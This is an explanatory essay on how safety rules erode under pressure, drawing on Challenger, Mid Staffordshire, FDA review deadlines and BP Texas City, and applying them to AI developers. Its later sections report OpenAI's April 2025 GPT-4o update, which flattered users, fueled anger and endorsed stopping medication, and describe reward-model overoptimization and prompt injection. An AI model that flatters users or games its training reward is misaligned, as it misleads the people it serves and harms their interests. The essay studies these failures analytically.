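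*The natural lifespan of a safety policy* (Maurice, Auroy and Vincent, 2010) measured compliance with a new rule in an anesthesia department. The rule required anesthetists to record, on the day before surgery, which drugs they planned to use. The researchers examined 717 patient records from before the rule, just after it took effect, six months later and a year later. The staff did not know about the study. Compliance at first reached 86% for some of the required items, then eroded. A major trigger for the decline was a senior colleague who did not comply.

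The study covered one record-keeping rule in one department, and skipping an entry seldom has an immediate effect that a doctor would notice. It shows that compliance can decline, but not that the decline hurt patients. The decline happened without a sales target, so a falling compliance rate is not in itself evidence of a commercial cause.

Newcomers are well placed to notice a departure from a standard, but they may stop noticing it. In interviews for *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, one participant recalled a clinician who had arrived from elsewhere and found the hospital's process for obtaining blood for transfusion oddly loose. After a while, the clinician accepted it as the way things worked there.

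Medical staff often depart from protocols deliberately. *Identifying violation-provoking conditions in a healthcare setting* (2008), which is based on observations of and interviews with 23 consultant anesthetists, defines violations as intentional deviations from established protocols. Many of the NASA engineers, by contrast, thought they were complying, so reminding them of the rules would have done little.

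### How much 24 safe flights proved

Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If every flight carried the same independent risk of disaster, *p*, the chance of *n* safe flights in a row would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

After 24 safe flights, the 95% upper bound on the risk was still about 12% per flight. This bound is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05, which is 0.117. Dividing 3 by the number of successes gives a quick approximation, which is 12.5% here.

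| True risk per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights | Safe flights needed to rule out that risk with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 29 |
| 5% | 29% | 59 |
| 2% | 62% | 149 |
| 1% | 79% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

A shuttle with a 2% chance of killing its crew on each flight would therefore probably still have had a perfect record after 24 flights. Each safe return should have reassured NASA's engineers, but only slightly. Someone who initially thought a risk of 2% and a risk of 0.1% per flight equally likely should have gone from 50% to only 61% confidence in the lower figure after 24 safe flights.

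The calculation also favors NASA because it treats the flights as alike. The rings had worked on flights between 53 °F and 81 °F but had not been tested in flight at 31 °F. Counting safe landings treats a flight with a burned ring as the same kind of success as one with an intact ring, even though near misses can reveal a rising risk long before there are enough disasters to count.

### Structural secrecy and decoupling

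NASA had people whose job was to stop this. All booster decisions went through the Flight Readiness Review, a four-tier review meant to be adversarial. Vaughan attributes its failure to structural secrecy, in which the way an organization divides work and passes on information hides the seriousness of a problem from those responsible for oversight, even if nobody conceals anything. Each tier relied on the analysis of the engineers below it, so senior reviewers received the engineers' conclusion along with the data. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for funding and could not run their own tests, and its outside safety panel inspected only occasionally.

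The cold launch of January 1985 shows how information was lost between levels of review. An 18-page analysis presented at a middle level identified low temperature as a concern. By the top-level review, it had shrunk to a single chart that did not mention temperature. The chart described the risk as acceptable partly because of "redundancy", although NASA had formally stopped relying on the backup ring two years earlier.

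Vaughan exaggerates when she writes that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem. John Young, the chief of the Astronaut Office, called the joint "the secret seal" and wrote that nobody the astronauts knew had known about it. But headquarters did receive a full history of the erosion in August 1985, which the commission judged detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight. The briefing itself concluded that it was safe to keep flying, and NASA did, so seeing all the deviations together was not enough when they came with a reassuring interpretation.

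A different theory holds that the gap between rules and work can be useful to an organization. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organizations adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, then keep daily work separate so that the structures do not interfere with it. They called this decoupling. Nils Brunsson extended the idea in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), arguing that organizations can use strict talk to compensate for acting in the opposite way. A company that satisfies its critics with a demanding promise may find it easier to do something else.

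If structural secrecy is the cause, each team knows about its own small departure from the rules, but the total surprises the people in charge. Showing it to them should lead at least some of them to object. People may loosen the written limits openly, because they believe their reasons are good. If decoupling is the cause, the published rules stay strict, or become stricter after criticism, while the work hardly changes. Many insiders know that the work doesn't match the rules, and the organization avoids precise measurements that would reveal this. An internal report on the total then changes little unless outsiders see it too.

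The O-ring case mostly fits structural secrecy, but the joint's classification resembles decoupling. After 1982 the official list classified the joint as having no reliable backup, while managers kept making decisions as if it had one. Several testified that they thought the backup would work in all but the worst combinations of parts, which suggests sincere belief more than display. Frontier safety frameworks offer a better test of the two theories, because developers publish successive versions and then release models under them.

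### Was the drift visible beforehand?

Critics of these theories can object that anyone who knows an accident happened can find a slide toward it in the earlier decisions. At the time, those decisions may have looked like ordinary learning.

Some people at Thiokol saw the danger in advance. In July 1985, the engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that a similar failure in one of the joints between segments could mean "loss of human life". That October, his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report on the O-ring task force with the word "HELP!" These documents show that the danger could have been known, but they do not fully answer the objection, because large engineering projects produce many alarming memos about parts that never fail. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?* describes it as a seemingly universal truth that early warnings come to light after a major accident. Investigators might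 find similar warnings in organizations that had no accident. Vaughan found no comparable trail of memos from worried engineers in the period before the Columbia accident.

A calculation that someone could have done without knowing the outcome is better evidence. The night before the launch, managers compared the temperatures of only the flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern. When the commission included the undamaged flights, it found ring damage on all four flights at 63 °F or colder, but on only three of the 20 at 66 °F or warmer. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. The commission chose the temperature cutoff after the accident, which weakens that figure somewhat, but all the data were available before the launch.

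The anesthesia study also avoids hindsight, because it measured compliance at regular intervals instead of starting from an accident. So an organization can detect drift while it is happening. Telling whether the drift is dangerous is much harder, because some departures are harmless and others improve on a bad rule. Rasmussen's preferred remedy was to locate the boundary of safe operation and make it visible to the people working near it. For O-rings, that would have meant finding out at what temperature and with how much damage a joint stopped sealing, which could not be established by counting how often it had sealed so far.

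### What carries over to AI models

AI developers also gather experience one release at a time, and an A/B test compares each version with the previous one, not with a fixed baseline. If a looser rule produces no scandal, the people who proposed it can cite that as evidence when they propose loosening the rules again.

Willison (2025) relays such a warning from the security researcher Johann Rehberger about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that a model will read. Models do not reliably ignore such instructions, yet companies let them act on untrusted text. Usually nothing goes wrong, and over time, Rehberger argues, companies lower their guard or drop human oversight. They mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security, which is the same mistake as treating 24 safe flights as proof of a safe joint. Rehberger argues by analogy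 and does not measure how any company's safeguards changed.

The analogy is weaker for a model specification's rules on everyday conversation. NASA recovered its boosters from the sea after nearly every flight, took the joints apart and measured the damage to a thousandth of an inch. Its engineers saw the deviation and accepted it. A chatbot gives a harmful answer in a private conversation, and the harm may occur days later, away from the screen, so a developer may accept a looser rule without ever seeing its effects. There is also no single event, like an explosion, that proves the rule is unsafe. Harm to one user looks like a personal misfortune, and it is often unclear whether the chatbot caused it.

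Receiving few complaints can be misleading, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose users have 10 million conversations a day and the model mishandles a person in distress in one of every 10,000, or 1,000 times a day. If one failure in 50,000 leads to a complaint that reaches the people who write the rules, they hear of one about every 50 days. Suppose a change to the rule then triples the failures. Over the next month, the model would fail 90,000 times and the rule-writers could expect about two complaints. There is a 46% chance that they would receive one or none, which would also be normal for a month under the old rule.

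Developers have so many conversations that they could measure the effect of a rule in days, while NASA would have needed thousands of shuttle flights. In the same example, a random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about 10 failures before the change and 30 after it, a difference that is easy to see. Reviewers would still need a dependable way to recognize a failure, and users' privacy may limit what they can read.

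Unlike a burned O-ring, a looser rule for a chatbot sometimes helps people. A mistake is also easier to reverse, because a developer can restore a sentence to its policy and retrain a model much faster than Thiokol could have redesigned its boosters. Some of the proposed fixes for the boosters needed several years.

Catastrophic risks are closer to the shuttle's situation, because the feared event is rare and severe and there are few releases to learn from. If a developer has released 24 models without a catastrophe, that record alone gives the same upper bound on the chance of one as NASA's record did, about 12% per release, and only if the models were equally dangerous. But each new model is usually more capable than the last, as if each shuttle launch had taken place on a colder morning than the one before.

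## Targets and deadlines that displace safety in hospitals, drug review and refining

NASA's engineers accepted more damage to the shuttle because earlier flights had survived it. A numerical target can loosen a standard more directly. If a manager's job depends on a number, staff will tend to follow the rules that help them reach it and neglect those that slow them down, even though all the rules are still in force.

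Goodhart's law explains why such numbers become misleading. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Suppose a hospital has to keep waits in its emergency department under four hours. Staff can move a patient to another room and stop counting, which improves the recorded time but not the wait. They can also shorten the actual wait by examining patients less carefully, which makes the patients less safe. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled this problem in 1991. When a worker divides effort between two tasks and the employer can measure only one of them, a stronger reward for the measured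 task draws effort away from the other. The employer may then do better with a flat salary than with a bonus.

### Mid Staffordshire: four hours and £10 million

Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust, a public body, ran Stafford Hospital in central England. Between 2005 and 2009, many of its patients went without pain relief, help getting to the toilet, or food or water within reach. Hospitals in England had to see every emergency patient and move them out of the emergency department within four hours. Government guidance from 2003 said the target must not "in any way jeopardise the quality of clinical care" and allowed exceptions for patients whose condition required them to stay longer.

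Staff at Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust stopped following their guidance, although it had not changed. According to the Healthcare Commission's *Investigation into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2009), doctors left seriously ill patients to treat people with minor ailments who were about to exceed the four-hour waiting limit. Staff also moved patients to a clinical decision unit to "stop the clock", although nobody was there to monitor them. In *Independent Inquiry into care provided by Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2010), the lawyer Robert Francis found persuasive evidence that pressure to meet this target even led to attempts to fabricate records.

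One lapse did begin with a change of policy. In 2002 the hospital adopted "see and treat", under which a senior clinician would see each patient immediately. Triage, the initial sorting of patients by urgency, therefore seemed less important. A nurse practitioner told Francis that see and treat was not in place, but that the department had come to pull the triage nurse away first when it was short of staff. By 2008, receptionists with no clinical training were making the first assessment.

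The trust also had a financial target, which was to save £10 million, about 8% of its turnover, in 2006–07. At the same time, it was applying for foundation status, which would give it more independence from the government. It cut more than 150 posts, although it already had comparatively few staff. A new head of nursing called for a staffing review in December 2006. The review took until March 2008 and showed that the trust had been short of nurses even before the cuts.

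#### Who objected

Several people objected. A senior emergency consultant recalled writing papers for three successive management groups on how many nurses the department needed to be safe. The department changed groups three times between 2002 and 2007, and each time the discussion started again. Other staff filed incident reports, got no reply and stopped filing them. Patients complained too, but the board saw their complaints sorted into categories such as "communication", which hid what had happened.

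Other staff kept quiet out of fear. An emergency physician told Francis that nurses regularly came out of meetings crying after hearing that they could lose their jobs over breaches of the four-hour limit. Karen Morrey, the chief operating officer, agreed that missing targets was "a sacking offence", though she later said she had meant for board members. Morrey also said that regional health authorities and the Department of Health pressed the hospital to explain missed targets. Neither the regional authorities nor the Department was asking comparable questions about whether patients had been washed or fed.

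Francis rejected a campaign group's claim that the board had been duplicitous, and concluded that its members had acted in good faith. They paid attention to the figures they saw, and questioned every breach of the four-hour limit.

#### What the death figures can show

Neither investigation found that poor care at Stafford killed between 400 and 1,200 people, though this is the most famous claim about the hospital. The journalist Shaun Lintern traces the figure to a draft of the Healthcare Commission's report. The commission's chairman removed the figure before publication, but it leaked to the press.

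The figure comes from a standardized mortality ratio, which divides a hospital's deaths by the number expected for similar patients elsewhere and multiplies the result by 100. For adult emergency patients at the trust, the ratio was between 127 and 145 in the three years to 2008, and the Healthcare Commission judged that chance was unlikely to explain this. The trust had about 1,000 emergency deaths a year, so a ratio of 127 would imply about 787 expected deaths and 213 more than expected.

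That excess depends heavily on the hospital's records. If staff had failed to record how ill their patients were, and the expected number should have been 10% higher, the excess would fall from 213 to 134 with no difference in care. The trust blamed its high ratio on such poor recording. Digital Health reports that CHKS, a firm that analyzes hospital data, found the trust was not an outlier on a different benchmark.

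Brian Jarman, who devised the hospital mortality ratio, did not recognize the figure of 400 to 1,200 deaths, according to Full Fact's *How many people died "unnecessarily" at Mid Staffs?* *Have there been 13 000 needless deaths at 14 NHS trusts?*, by the statistician David Spiegelhalter (2013), quotes the head of a later review as calling the use of mortality ratios to count needless deaths "clinically meaningless and academically reckless". Spiegelhalter had led the statistical team for an earlier hospital inquiry that used the term "excess deaths", and he regretted the term because people so easily turn it into "needless deaths".

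Francis concluded that nobody could safely infer a number of avoidable deaths from the ratios, but that the ratios should have prompted a serious investigation of care. This seems right. A high ratio is a reason to read patients' notes, which is the only way to judge whether a particular death was avoidable. When the commission read the notes of 30 patients who had died, it found that the care of many of these patients had been unsatisfactory in at least one respect.

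#### Did the target cause it?

The investigators counted posts, beds and deaths, but they inferred from witnesses' accounts that the targets had damaged care. The witnesses were not a random sample, because people with a grievance are more likely to contact an inquiry, but former staff and patients independently described the same failures.

Every emergency department in England had the same four-hour target. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye (2018) estimated its effect across the country from the bunching of patient departures just before the four-hour mark. The target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes on average. It distorted some medical decisions, such as whom to admit, but appeared to reduce deaths among those patients by 14%.

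The waiting target alone is a poor explanation for what happened at Stafford. A department with enough doctors can meet a time limit by working faster or calling a colleague. Stafford had cut its staff and kept the limit, so extra time for one patient had to come from another. The savings and waiting targets together were probably more dangerous than either would have been alone, although neither investigation tested this by comparing Stafford with other hospitals.

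### Drug approvals just before a deadline

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. Since 1992, companies have also paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviewers, and in return the agency has promised to decide on time. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the FDA aimed in 2008 to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs. Average review times had fallen from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

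The deadlines did not change the legal standard for safety. No law forces the FDA to meet them, and the agency can meet one by refusing a drug or asking for more data. But Congress has to renew the fee program every five years, so the FDA has a strong reason to meet them.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the effect in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). They found that after the deadlines took effect, FDA approvals of drugs with new active ingredients piled up in the weeks just before a deadline. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

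| Problem after approval | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means that the odds of withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline as for other drugs. If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, about 10% of the deadline drugs would be. The interval is very wide because withdrawals are rare. From the same 2% baseline, it runs from 2.6%, a negligible increase, to 36%, a very serious one. The third outcome is also only a weak sign of danger, since a company may stop making a tablet because it sells badly.

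#### The FDA's challenge and the later studies

Three FDA staff members, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, replied in the same journal that the study's data contained errors and that the agency's own records did not support the study's conclusion. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data and maintained that drugs approved just before a deadline still had more safety problems.

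Later work mostly supports the 2008 study. With a larger dataset, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay, Moffitt and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved close to a deadline. A separate team, Downing, Shah, Aminawung and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Those approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events, with a confidence interval of 1.19 to 3.05. The effect is smaller than in the 2008 study, and the estimate is much more precise.

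In the 2017 data, drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had safety events at less than half the rate of other drugs, so speed itself was not the problem. The Harvard Gazette's (2008) description of the original study as a finding about drugs "fast-tracked by the FDA" is therefore misleading. A review may finish quickly because the evidence was clear, and may run up to its deadline because someone had doubts and ran out of time.

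The main weakness of the studies is that difficult drugs take longer to review and are more likely to cause trouble later, so they could be overrepresented near the deadline even if reviewers never rushed. Researchers can adjust for the type of drug and the disease it treats, but not for everything that worried a reviewer.

Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li (2021) found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that regulators in several countries approve more drugs in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, and that drugs approved at those times have more serious side effects. The calendar does not make a drug harder to assess, which partly rules out difficulty as the explanation. However, regulators may choose which files to finish before a holiday, so the comparison falls short of a randomized trial.

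In a 2002 survey by the US health department's inspector general, 18% of the FDA reviewers who responded said they had felt pressure to approve a drug, or recommend approving it, despite reservations. The survey did not establish whether the pressure came from deadlines, companies or superiors who honestly disagreed. There is fairly good statistical evidence that deadlines matter at the FDA, but little evidence of how they affected any particular decision. At Stafford, by contrast, the effect of targets on particular decisions is better documented than their statistical effect.

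### Texas City: few injuries and a decaying plant

On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a tower that separates liquid hydrocarbons when they overfilled it. Flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack, and its vapor exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

The US Chemical Safety Board's report *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) found that the tower's level gauge showed less than 10 feet of liquid and a falling level when the tower held more than 150 feet. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound. The liquid had also risen abnormally high in most of the tower's startups over the previous five years, but nobody had investigated those startups as near misses.

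Written rules covered most of this. A federal standard from 1992 required refineries to maintain critical equipment and investigate near misses. BP's startup procedure specified how full the tower should be, and company policy required a safety review before the restart, but no review took place. In 1977 Amoco, which owned the refinery before merging with BP, barred new vent stacks of this type because they release flammable material into the air instead of burning it in a flare. Yet when the old stack wore out in 1997, Amoco replaced it with another of the same type.

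The rules stayed in place, but people stopped following them. The board described a "check the box" mentality, in which staff signed off on safety requirements they had not met.

#### The wrong safety number

BP closely tracked its rate of personal injuries, such as falls, cuts and burns, and the rate at Texas City was low. But that rate is a poor measure of process safety, which means keeping flammable and toxic materials inside the equipment.

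A refinery's injury rate can fall while an explosion becomes much more likely. Suppose a refinery has 20 minor injuries a year and a 2% annual chance of an explosion. Managers run a campaign about handrails and ladders, which halves the injuries, but they also cut the maintenance budget, which raises the chance of an explosion to 10%.

After the accident, BP appointed a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five US refineries. The panel reported in January 2007 that BP had relied mainly on injury rates to judge process safety, and that this had given it a false sense of confidence. The refinery's bonus scheme reinforced this habit, because it gave costs much more weight than safety and based the safety part on personal injuries.

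BP's executives also sought a 25% budget cut at the refineries in 1999, and another 25% for 2005, when much of the equipment at Texas City was already in disrepair.

#### Warnings from inside

Texas City's managers knew the site was dangerous. Outside consultants hired by the plant manager, Don Parus, surveyed the workers and reported in January 2005 that they had never seen a site where so many felt they could die that day. A safety plan for 2005 listed as a key risk that someone would be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months.

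These people were able to give their warnings, unlike some of the nurses at Stafford, who stayed silent out of fear. BP increased spending on maintenance in the last years before the accident, but the board judged the response "too little, too late". The warnings were about an accident that might happen in the future, while managers had to meet the budget that year. Managers who wanted reassurance could also point to the injury rate.

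The two investigations reached different conclusions about cost-cutting. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that years of it had left the refinery vulnerable to a catastrophe. The Baker panel found that BP had not always provided the resources that process safety needed, but did not find enough information to conclude that BP had intentionally withheld them to save money. These conclusions are compatible, because the panel's task did not include finding the cause of the explosion, and budget cuts can leave maintenance underfunded even if no executive decides to sacrifice safety. The cuts and the disrepair are well documented, but the link between the cuts and the explosion is an inference. It is a strong inference for training and maintenance, though the operators might have overfilled the tower at a better-funded plant too.

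### What carries over to AI developers

In all three cases, the people under pressure could not easily change the most important rule, so the pressure affected their practice instead. The government issued the guidance on the four-hour target, Congress set the standard for drugs, and a federal agency wrote the refinery standard. Reading the guidance would not have revealed the problems with Stafford's care.

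An AI developer writes its own model specification and frontier safety framework, so commercial pressure can affect the text, the practice or both. If managers at Stafford had controlled the guidance, they could have redefined a "clinical exception" and then complied fully with the new definition. To detect such a change at an AI company, an outsider has to compare versions of the rule and test how the model behaves. California's Senate Bill 53 only partly narrows this difference between AI developers and the hospital, since the developer still decides most of what its framework contains.

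Goodhart's law applies to AI training almost literally, because training pushes a model to raise a score. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large model as a stand-in for true human judgment and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. When they optimized a chatbot against one of the smaller models, that model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. This happened without any staff under pressure to meet a target. A developer that adds user approval to its training scores should expect something similar wherever users approve of responses that don't serve their interests.

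The lesson from Texas City applies to the safety metrics a developer chooses. The share of everyday conversations in which a model gives a harmful answer resembles an injury rate. It is worth reducing, but steady improvement provides almost no information about whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. A company that reports only this share to its board may reassure the board about the weapons risk as well.

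Commercial metrics such as daily users and revenue are also worse targets than the four-hour emergency wait in one respect, because they are less closely tied to users' welfare. Waiting is bad for emergency patients, so a hospital that cut waits only to meet the target could still save lives. Nobody has shown that raising the rate at which users return makes a chatbot safer.

Outside regulators did not prevent any of the three failures, and at Stafford the authorities passed on the pressure to meet the target. Regulators did make the failures easier to study, because the Healthcare Commission could demand records and researchers could look up the date of every drug approval. An AI developer's launch deadlines are usually internal, and the company that sets the date also decides whether the model is ready.

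A developer can quickly measure a change in its model's answers, but it would struggle to find out whether rushed launches cause more problems. Carpenter and colleagues had decades of drug approvals to study and still got a wide confidence interval, from 1.3 to 27.8. A developer has far fewer launches to compare.

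## Usage metrics and the rules for how a model behaves

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI had a written rule against flattery and never loosened it. But the company changed the model's training, then launched the update largely because users liked the result. OpenAI published an account of the decision, and journalists later interviewed the staff involved, so outsiders can follow this launch more closely than most.

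### OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, staff tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them into one model. The April changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and more recent data.

One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to favor answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment, in its May 2 post-mortem, was that the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear.

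Earlier research had found the same weakness in human approval. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a 2023 Anthropic study that used 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that lava is the only hazard in a volcanic eruption. Models trained to predict human preferences often favored a well-written answer that affirmed the misconception over a more accurate one.

The updated GPT-4o did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. In the "vibe checks", some testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, these testers did not explicitly raise sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

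OpenAI then had to decide whether a few people's impressions should stop an update that had good numbers. It launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides complimenting users, the model had validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. In one of the user reports that Georgetown Law collected, the model endorsed a decision to stop taking medication.

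In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed its focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction instead. That would be an improvement only if OpenAI measured satisfaction by something other than continued use. Someone who has come to depend on a chatbot may be satisfied with it for months.

In its May post-mortem, OpenAI made a more useful promise to let bad behavior block a launch even if the only evidence was a proxy measurement or testers' judgment. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to announce even subtle updates. It had said little about this update because it expected the effect to be small.

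### What employees told The New York Times

The New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers produced many candidate versions of the April update and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the answers of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

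OpenAI did not always care about usage figures. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, said that the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023, and that colleagues who were used to judging a demonstration by whether it impressed people asked why usage would matter.

The objection to HH came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team had spent years making the chatbot warmer, so it did not object to friendliness in general. One member told the Times that HH seemed off to the team, which thought it was too quick to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. The company released HH even though the team had objected and, according to three employees, had set up an internal Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

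The Slack channel is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's post-mortem. If staff were discussing sycophancy there before the launch, some of them had identified the problem, but the post-mortem mentions only a vague sense that something was wrong. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion took place outside formal testing, or if "sycophancy" was the reporters' word for a complaint about tone. The dated messages would show whether OpenAI mainly lacked a test or had a clear warning and gave more weight to the usage figures.

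The accounts also differ on which numbers mattered. OpenAI listed "usage patterns" among the measures for its A/B tests, a phrase broad enough to cover return rates, but did not say how much each measure counted. It told the Times that it aims for "healthy engagement" and wants to help users thrive. OpenAI itself said that user approval decided the launch, so the evidence for that is strong. The evidence that the return rate contributed is weaker because it comes from unnamed employees who described the test results and not the final discussion.

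#### Back to the March version

OpenAI replaced HH with its late-March predecessor, known internally as GG. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company did not want to go back further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding.

The rollback therefore undid only the latest step. GG looked acceptable next to HH, but a reviewer who compared both with a fixed baseline from before March would have seen two steps toward flattery. A less flattering default model, GPT-5, arrived in August.

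#### Other explanations

A mistake unrelated to metrics may have contributed to the problem. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the update launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects on the model's behavior. This fits OpenAI's report that changing the system prompt on Sunday removed much of the harm. But OpenAI later withdrew the whole model, and its staff traced the problem to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked.

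Georgetown Law also notes that many safety researchers had left in the preceding year and that OpenAI had reportedly cut the time for safety testing sharply. These facts show that the company was in a hurry, but they explain little about this launch. None of the existing safety tests measured flattery, so more time for them would not have revealed it.

### How a small weight reverses a ranking

An invented example shows how approval can win even when it counts for much less than the primary signal. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid answer scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of *w* and the primary signal has the remaining 1 − *w*, the totals are:

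- Candid answer: 0.7(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.7 − 0.3*w*
- Flattering answer: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

| Weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 1/6 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

The two answers tie when approval has a weight of one sixth, or about 0.17. At 0.2, the flattering answer scores higher overall, even though the primary signal favors the candid answer and counts four times as much as approval. Training then makes the model more likely to flatter in response to similar questions.

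If the candid answer leads by *d* on the primary signal and the flattering answer leads by *g* on approval, the ranking reverses when approval's weight *w* exceeds *d*/(*d* + *g*). Here that threshold is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or one sixth. If the company improved its primary signal to penalize flattery more heavily, and the candid answer's lead grew from 0.1 to 0.4, the threshold would rise to four ninths. A manager who knows only that approval has "a small weight" therefore cannot tell whether the weight is low enough to keep the candid answer ahead.

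In most conversations the two signals agree. Someone who asks for help with a broken spreadsheet formula gives a thumbs-up to a formula that works. Adding the approval signal can therefore improve most answers while making worse the few where the user hopes to hear something untrue. The average over all answers will probably still rise.

The A/B test could not correct for this because it also measured approval. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups will earn more of them in a trial, much as Goodhart's law predicts. The good result showed that the training had worked, but it was much weaker evidence that the answers were good for users.

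The example is simpler than OpenAI's training. It shows only that a modest change in the weights is enough to produce what OpenAI described.

### The rule stayed the same

The Model Spec in force at the launch was two weeks old. In it, OpenAI (2025) compared the model to a conscientious employee who "shouldn't just say 'yes' to everything (like a sycophant)" and who may politely push back when a request conflicts with the user's interests. A separate section was headed "Don't be sycophantic". According to the passage Georgetown Law quotes, a model asked for a critique should behave like "a firm sounding board", not "a sponge that doles out praise".

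HH did the opposite. When a user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential".

This was practice drift, so an outsider comparing successive versions of the Model Spec in April 2025 would have found nothing wrong. The pressure from user approval affected the reward weights and the launch decision, which the public cannot see.

The written rule still had some value, because it let users call the flattery a defect instead of a matter of taste, and OpenAI cited it when admitting the mistake. But no launch test checked for flattery, and OpenAI conceded in the post-mortem that stating its goals was not enough without strong tests of whether the model met them.

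OpenAI has since made the text more explicit. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 version warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails to use its abilities where people need them most. It tells the model to consider how a user might react to learning of an overlooked consequence, and to leave the decision to the user. A test for flattery could apply the same standard by having people rate an answer again once they know how their plan turned out.

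### "No other objectives"

Sometime between April and October 27, 2025, OpenAI gave its ban on pursuing revenue a separate root-level section called "No other objectives". The company inserted it between the section on the letter and spirit of instructions and "Assume best intentions", which were adjacent in the April text. OpenAI therefore tightened its written rules on commercial goals while return rates were an important measure for its product team.

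The section covers only revenue for OpenAI and other providers of large language models, which is narrower than its title suggests. A shop that builds a sales assistant on the model may still instruct it to steer customers toward the shop's own products.

The section also restricts the model's goals, but a model can serve a commercial metric without having a commercial goal. HH could have flattered people without any tendency to seek revenue, because its training rewarded approval and the company then chose the version users preferred.

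In March 2026, OpenAI read into the section a commitment against "non-beneficial time-on-site" that also covers the company's intentions in training. The October 2025 text does not mention time on site, though it says its list of forbidden goals is incomplete. This broader reading is more demanding because it would apply to the people who choose the reward signals.

Even so, the word "non-beneficial" is open to wide interpretation. Before the launch, the extra visits to HH looked beneficial because users said they preferred its answers. A product team could have released HH sincerely believing that it was keeping the commitment. To apply the commitment, OpenAI needs a measure of benefit that does not come from usage or approval.

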